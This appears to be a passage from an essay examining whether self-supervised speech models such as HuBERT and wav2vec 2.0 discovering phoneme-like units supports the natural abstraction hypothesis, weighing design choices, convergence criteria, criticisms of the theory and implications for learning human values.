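If all four are true, even a learner quite unlike a person should arrive at most human concepts.

No one discussed here defends the whole argument. Hsu and colleagues state that HuBERT learns without transcripts, which is a weaker claim than the first premise. Speech researchers report matches with phonemes, features and syllables, each with qualifications. Wentworth holds that compact summaries, such as the energy of a gas, belong to the world rather than the observer, and he extends this idea to most human concepts. The reconstruction adds the steps of applying his claims to speech models and treating the models' success as evidence for those claims.

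### Human choices behind the training

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT train without transcripts or a list of phonemes, which is the best support for the first premise. But people still make many choices before, during and after training.

They start with the recordings. Sampling them 16,000 times per second preserves only frequencies below 8,000 hertz, which include most of what people need to understand speech. *An Ontology of Representations* makes the general point that microphones cover the range of human hearing because people designed them to. Many of the recordings are audiobooks, in which one person at a time reads clearly in a quiet room.

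Engineers choose frames of 20 milliseconds, so each phone spans a few frames. A network with half-second frames could not give each phone its own label. For HuBERT, they also make the first training labels from acoustic features based on human hearing. After training, researchers choose how many clusters to make, and DiscoPhon's one-to-one track supplies the number of phonemes. They often use phoneme labels to help choose the layer, as Poli and colleagues and Higuchi and colleagues did.

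Well-known speech models also agree partly because engineers across the field keep designs that help with speech recognition. A network that predicted sound equally well but divided it along quite different lines would have made a poor speech recogniser, and few people would have heard of it.

A rough calculation limits how much the choices made after training can explain. Picking one of 12 layers conveys at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, and picking one of ten cluster counts adds about 3.3. Specifying which of forty phonemes each of 500 units belongs to can take

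$$500\times\log_2 40\approx 2{,}660\ \text{bits}$$

So these choices can only select among structures that training has already produced, not write a phoneme inventory into a network. The calculation is less reassuring about the design itself, because a single choice can convey a great deal if one of the options already contains the answer. For example, it takes only one bit to choose a finished phoneme recogniser over an untrained network.

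The hearing-based features are the design choice most likely to have built phonemes into the result, but they don't contain phonemes in a usable form. Clusters of those features match phonemes far less well than clusters of HuBERT's vectors do. And wav2vec 2.0, which doesn't use those features, still separated Dutch phones better than a network of the same design trained on other sounds.

The first premise is therefore true if it means only that the models receive no phoneme labels, but not if it means that they develop without human influence. People created conditions in which sounds about as long as phonemes were easy to learn, and then looked for phonemes where they were easiest to find. This matters most for the claim about a "wide variety" of minds, because the models are a hand-picked sample.

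### Agreement or a different division

Whether the models match human categories depends on which of the four senses of convergence is meant. Probes can recover phonemes from the vectors, and phonemes organise the geometry fairly well, at least when the neighbouring sounds are the same. The many-to-one match is partial, and there is no one-to-one match.

The many-to-one case raises a question that the scores can't settle. Suppose that every unit belonged to exactly one phoneme, with several units for each. In terms of entropy, with *U* for the unit and *P* for the phoneme,

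$$H(P\mid U)=0,\qquad H(U\mid P)>0$$

Each unit would belong to only one phoneme, but a phoneme could include several units. Russian and English colour words are related in a similar way. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, and an English speaker can translate both as "blue" because the outer boundary of blue is the same in both languages. If a language had one word for half of blue and half of green, that word would cross the English boundary between the two colours, and neither "blue" nor "green" would always translate it correctly.

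Under the theory of natural latents, a finer division of this kind counts as agreement, because the translation theorem requires only that Alice can work out her latent from Bob's. But a separate unit for every frame would meet this standard too, so a useful standard has to include how hard the translation is.

Three AI safety researchers raised the same problem for the theory in general when they reviewed Wentworth's programme in 2023. Their example is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in the input. Two minds could likewise share an abstraction, in the sense that both contain the same information, and never understand each other. Wentworth agreed and said that the encoding of abstractions had become his main concern.

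Speech models provide evidence on this point, which the theory did not address. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed less than a minute of labelled speech to read phones from WavLM's feature directions, so translation needs little labelled data, at least for phones. However, even with DiscoPhon's best possible translation, some phonemes come out as others, so some units cross phoneme boundaries rather than just subdividing phonemes.

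It is also debatable whether a concept has to form a cluster. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that compares learners to sharks and dolphins, describes a scatter of dots drawn from two overlapping sources and then smoothly warped. The dots no longer form visible clusters, but the shortest description of the scatter still includes two sources, and a learner who finds that description can guess fairly well which source produced each dot. Another commenter objects that without clusters there are no concepts, and that clusters depend on the chosen dimensions, since colours that are close together in one colour system may be far apart in another. If the first commenter is right, k-means is a poor test of whether a network has phonemes. The second commenter's point about dimensions applies to speech too, because neighbouring sounds can push two examples of /p/ apart.

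The hypothesis makes a further demand on the match. In the discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that rejects the hypothesis, a defender explains that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set, and that less capable learners use different parts of it. The 2023 critics illustrate this with a gear that has speed ω and temperature *T*. A learner could track the two separately, or it could track a mixture such as

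$$\omega^{\alpha}\,T^{\beta}$$

for any α and β. If all the mixtures were equally good, learners could differ in endless small ways. The hypothesis implies that they will settle on speed and temperature.

This demand concerns which variables a learner tracks, so a speech model can meet it even though its representation of voicing is graded. But the model has to track voicing itself rather than some mixture of voicing with other properties. The vector arithmetic of Choi and colleagues can't distinguish the two cases, because it would succeed equally often with some such mixtures. Some of the best evidence that models share structure with linguistics therefore doesn't test whether that structure is discrete in this sense.

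### Shared pressures

There is good experimental evidence for a limited form of the third premise. Networks with the same design as speech models but trained on environmental sound lack much of the speech models' linguistic structure, so some of that structure must come from the speech. Replacing the transformer with Mamba left the match with phones largely intact. But these experiments change one thing at a time within a family of similar learners, so they don't settle the question of what would happen outside that family.

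*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives an example from vision in which a model's agreement with people depended on its design. Standard image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a change that a person can barely see can make a classifier label an apple a toaster. A research team trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required the answers to be consistent. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could understand. For instance, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and made the white of the cloud into snow. The photographs alone had not been enough to produce a human-like concept of a mountain.

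A similar test for speech would adjust a recording to maximize the probability that a network assigns to [b], then ask listeners what they heard. Choi and colleagues came close when they added voicing to WavLM's vectors and turned the result back into sound. But they measured the sound's acoustic properties instead of asking listeners, and their vocoder was trained to produce natural speech, which may have hidden any strangeness in the vectors.

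One reply in the same discussion is that learners need to share only two pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, and that nearly every mind is under both. The commenter adds that if learners had to share more than this, convergence would be too weak to be worth caring about. In speech, these two pressures seem to leave the choice of units largely open, since Kamper found words only slightly more economical than phones. Frame length, the size of the hidden gaps and the number of cuts probably have a large effect on which units a model learns.

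Differences in the senses may matter less than one would expect. Some deaf-blind people understand speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat, a method called Tadoma. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* cites this against the post's view that learners with different senses will form different abstractions. Tadoma shows that hearing isn't necessary for learning the categories of speech. But its users have human brains and human teachers, so it is little evidence about minds that have neither.

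### Speech as a code

Even a learner with no human biases might find phonemes for a reason unrelated to natural abstractions. People put the differences between phonemes into speech so that other people can decode it. Human ears can detect the difference between "pat" and "bat", for example, and English listeners know to listen for it.

Morse code illustrates the problem. A network trained to predict recordings of Morse code would soon separate short tones from long ones. This would show only that the network could infer a code from examples of its use, not that dots and dashes are a natural way to divide up the world. *An Ontology of Representations* makes a similar objection to evidence from images and text. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so models trained on both find what human pictures and descriptions have in common.

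The published discussion of codes is about bees' dances. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that a honeybee can tell from another bee's dance how far away the nectar is. People don't form this concept unless they study bees, and it took them years to work out. The post uses this as evidence that abstractions depend on goals. One commenter draws the opposite conclusion, because people did come to understand the dance despite having very different senses and goals from bees.

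Another commenter distinguishes distance from the units used to measure it. The metre is a convention, and other cultures have measured in cubits and stadia, but they all had a concept of distance. Bees switch from one dance to another when food is beyond a certain distance, and that threshold may mean nothing outside a beehive.

The phonemes of a particular language look more like a convention, such as the metre, than a natural quantity, such as distance. English has two categories where Thai has three, and a different history would presumably have produced other inventories. Voicing is a better candidate for a natural abstraction, because WavLM's feature directions worked about as well on 95 other languages as on English. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore welcome the failure of the one-to-one match, because learners should find the features rather than the local convention. That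 is reasonable, but it concedes that phonemes are not the human category the models match. The argument would also have been more convincing if it had been made as a prediction before the results were known.

A good reply to the complaint that speech is a code is that people are part of the world, and so are the regularities they create. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game that helps to show this, in which a player flips one square at a time on a grid of 36 black or white squares. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for a white rim and a black centre. According to the post, if each plays alone, the first will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while the second will form "rim" and "centre". A commenter then puts both players on the same board. Now the first player also needs "rim" and "centre" to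 predict what the second will do.

Speech models are like the first player, because the sounds they predict are mostly other people's actions. The reply therefore succeeds, but it supports a different conclusion, which is that a learner that must predict people will learn the categories people act on. For AI alignment, this may be nearly as useful as the original hypothesis, as long as engineers keep training AI systems on human data. *An Ontology of Representations* warns that this depends on current training methods, which could change, unlike the structure of the world.

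Sounds that nobody makes for a listener would be a better test of the original hypothesis than speech. The studies described here use networks trained on environmental sound only as controls for speech. Researchers could also cluster the vectors from these networks and check whether the resulting units correspond to rain, engines or breaking glass.

### From phonemes to human values

The last premise extends the result from speech to concepts in general. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that compact summaries of the world must exist fairly often, because science could not work as it does without them. This is good support for the claim that many such summaries exist, but it does not show which human concepts are among them, or that a given concept resembles a phoneme in the ways that made phonemes learnable.

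Speech is an unusually favourable case. At the speaking rate of the example phrase "she just had a baby", an hour of speech contains about 44,000 phones, so each of forty phonemes occurs about 1,100 times on average. Each occurrence leaves a physical trace at a particular moment, and linguists mostly agree on how to label it.

Numbers have no such trace, which suggests that a concept can be useful to almost any mind without fitting the theory well. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* offers "one", "two" and "three" as obvious natural abstractions. A reader of the 2023 critique asked how redundancy could account for there being three objects on the floor of a room: a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water. No single object shows that there are three. The redundancy condition can be met only by treating whole groups of three things as the observations, which requires someone to have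 grouped them already.

Human values are even less like phonemes. People who hear the same facts can disagree about whether a decision was fair, and fairness doesn't occur at a particular moment in a recording. Wentworth distinguishes between the things people care about and human values themselves. For example, liberty might be something people care about, while their values include why it matters and what they would give up for it. He initially gave about a 70% chance that the hypothesis is true and the things people care about are natural abstractions, and later raised this to at least 85%. He was less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions, and regarded large differences between cultures as the main kind of argument against this.

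The speech results fit this distinction. Models do better with properties of the sound, such as voicing, than with groupings that depend on how a language uses a sound, such as the /p/ shared by "peak" and "speak". Training on transcripts or word labels often helps with these groupings. If this pattern extends beyond speech, learners should find the objects and events that people care about more readily than how people use them to judge what is good. This extrapolates from a single domain, but it is consistent with Wentworth's own doubts.

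*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* illustrates the stakes with Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model. Some people believe it learned a general concept of goodness in training. If that concept is natural, it should still match the human one when a powerful system acts on it. If it is only convergent, the two could agree in ordinary cases but diverge under strong optimisation, as happened with the apple and the toaster. A commenter guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction for minds in general but allows that it might be one for a mind trying to predict people, which would put goodness in the same position as the rim and centre of the grid.

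### Criticisms of the underlying theory

Some published criticisms apply to the theory regardless of what the speech models have learned. The 2023 critics objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. In their example, two particles are always either both on the left or both on the right. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so that information is redundant. But physicists can equally describe the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles. Only the centre then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

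The same thing happens with a vowel. Suppose two frames each contain the vowel *v* plus some noise of their own, so that *x*₁ = *v* + *n*₁ and *x*₂ = *v* + *n*₂. Someone could describe them by their average and their difference instead:

$$\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}=v+\frac{n_1+n_2}{2},\qquad x_1-x_2=n_1-n_2$$

Either frame reveals the vowel, but in the second description only the average does.

Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them and no learner's senses mix up distant places by default. The critics were unconvinced because the centre of a group of particles is an ordinary thing to describe. His reply is fairly strong for speech, since sound reaches every ear and microphone in time order. But it doesn't determine whether the observations should be frames, words or speakers, and that choice decides whether the phoneme is a natural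 latent.

Another complaint was that the early theorems held only for infinitely many variables. Nate Soares objected in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* that they could not explain the concept of a window, since there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth admitted in reply that he had underestimated the difficulty of the finite case. His 2025 translation theorem with Lorell largely resolves this problem, because it gives explicit error bounds for as few as two observations. The bounds can still be too loose to be useful, as in the example of a phoneme with a single cue on each side.

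The critics also worried that nobody had run a major experiment nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He answered that he ran experiments when he could learn something from them, and mentioned simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits. Speech research has since produced much larger experiments, but they test a category that linguists chose. None of the studies described here first measured whether phonemes meet the mediation and redundancy conditions in real recordings, so a mismatch between models and phonemes could mean either that the theory is wrong or that phonemes were never natural latents.

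### Whether one learner's failure could count

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can explain away any counterexample. They can say that a learner has no concept of blue because its camera is black-and-white, or that someone from an isolated island has no concept of a laptop because there are none there. If a program stores the right move for every square of the grid and never needs the concept "top half", they can say that it had unlimited memory and so no pressure to be brief. After enough exceptions, the hypothesis applies only to learners that are alike in every respect, which the post calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis".

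A defender's answer in the discussion is more definite than the post expects:

| Two learners differ in | Would a failure to share abstractions count against the hypothesis? |
| --- | --- |
| Their environment | No |
| Their senses | Less so, unless both are highly capable; people can't see infrared but learned to detect it |
| Their goals, or the pressures that shaped them | Yes, if both have developed general abilities |

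According to the defender, a mind could in principle reason correctly without natural abstractions, but it would need enormous amounts of computation or data.

These rules do make the hypothesis testable, but they exempt most speech models. HuBERT has one sense, one task and no access to meaning, so a defender can say that its abilities are too narrow for a missing phoneme to matter. The same exemption weakens its successes. If *H* is the hypothesis and *S* is a successful match, Bayes' rule gives

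$$\frac{P(H\mid S)}{P(\neg H\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid H)}{P(S\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a match has a probability of 90% if the hypothesis is true and 30% if it is false. A match then triples the odds that the hypothesis is true, and a failure divides them by seven. A defender who says that failure would be unsurprising has to lower the first probability. If the probabilities are instead 50% and 40%, a match raises the odds by only a quarter, and a failure lowers them by a sixth. The defender therefore can't count the matches as strong evidence and dismiss the failures.

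General-purpose systems that work with sound, text and images would be closer to the learners the defender has in mind. But many of them learn from text that people wrote, which already contains human categories.

*Abstractions are not Natural* also reports a suggestion to replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement. Small changes in a learner's goals should change its abstractions only slightly, and only vastly different goals should change them a lot. Researchers could test this with speech by changing a network's training task in small steps and measuring how quickly its units stop matching the original network's.
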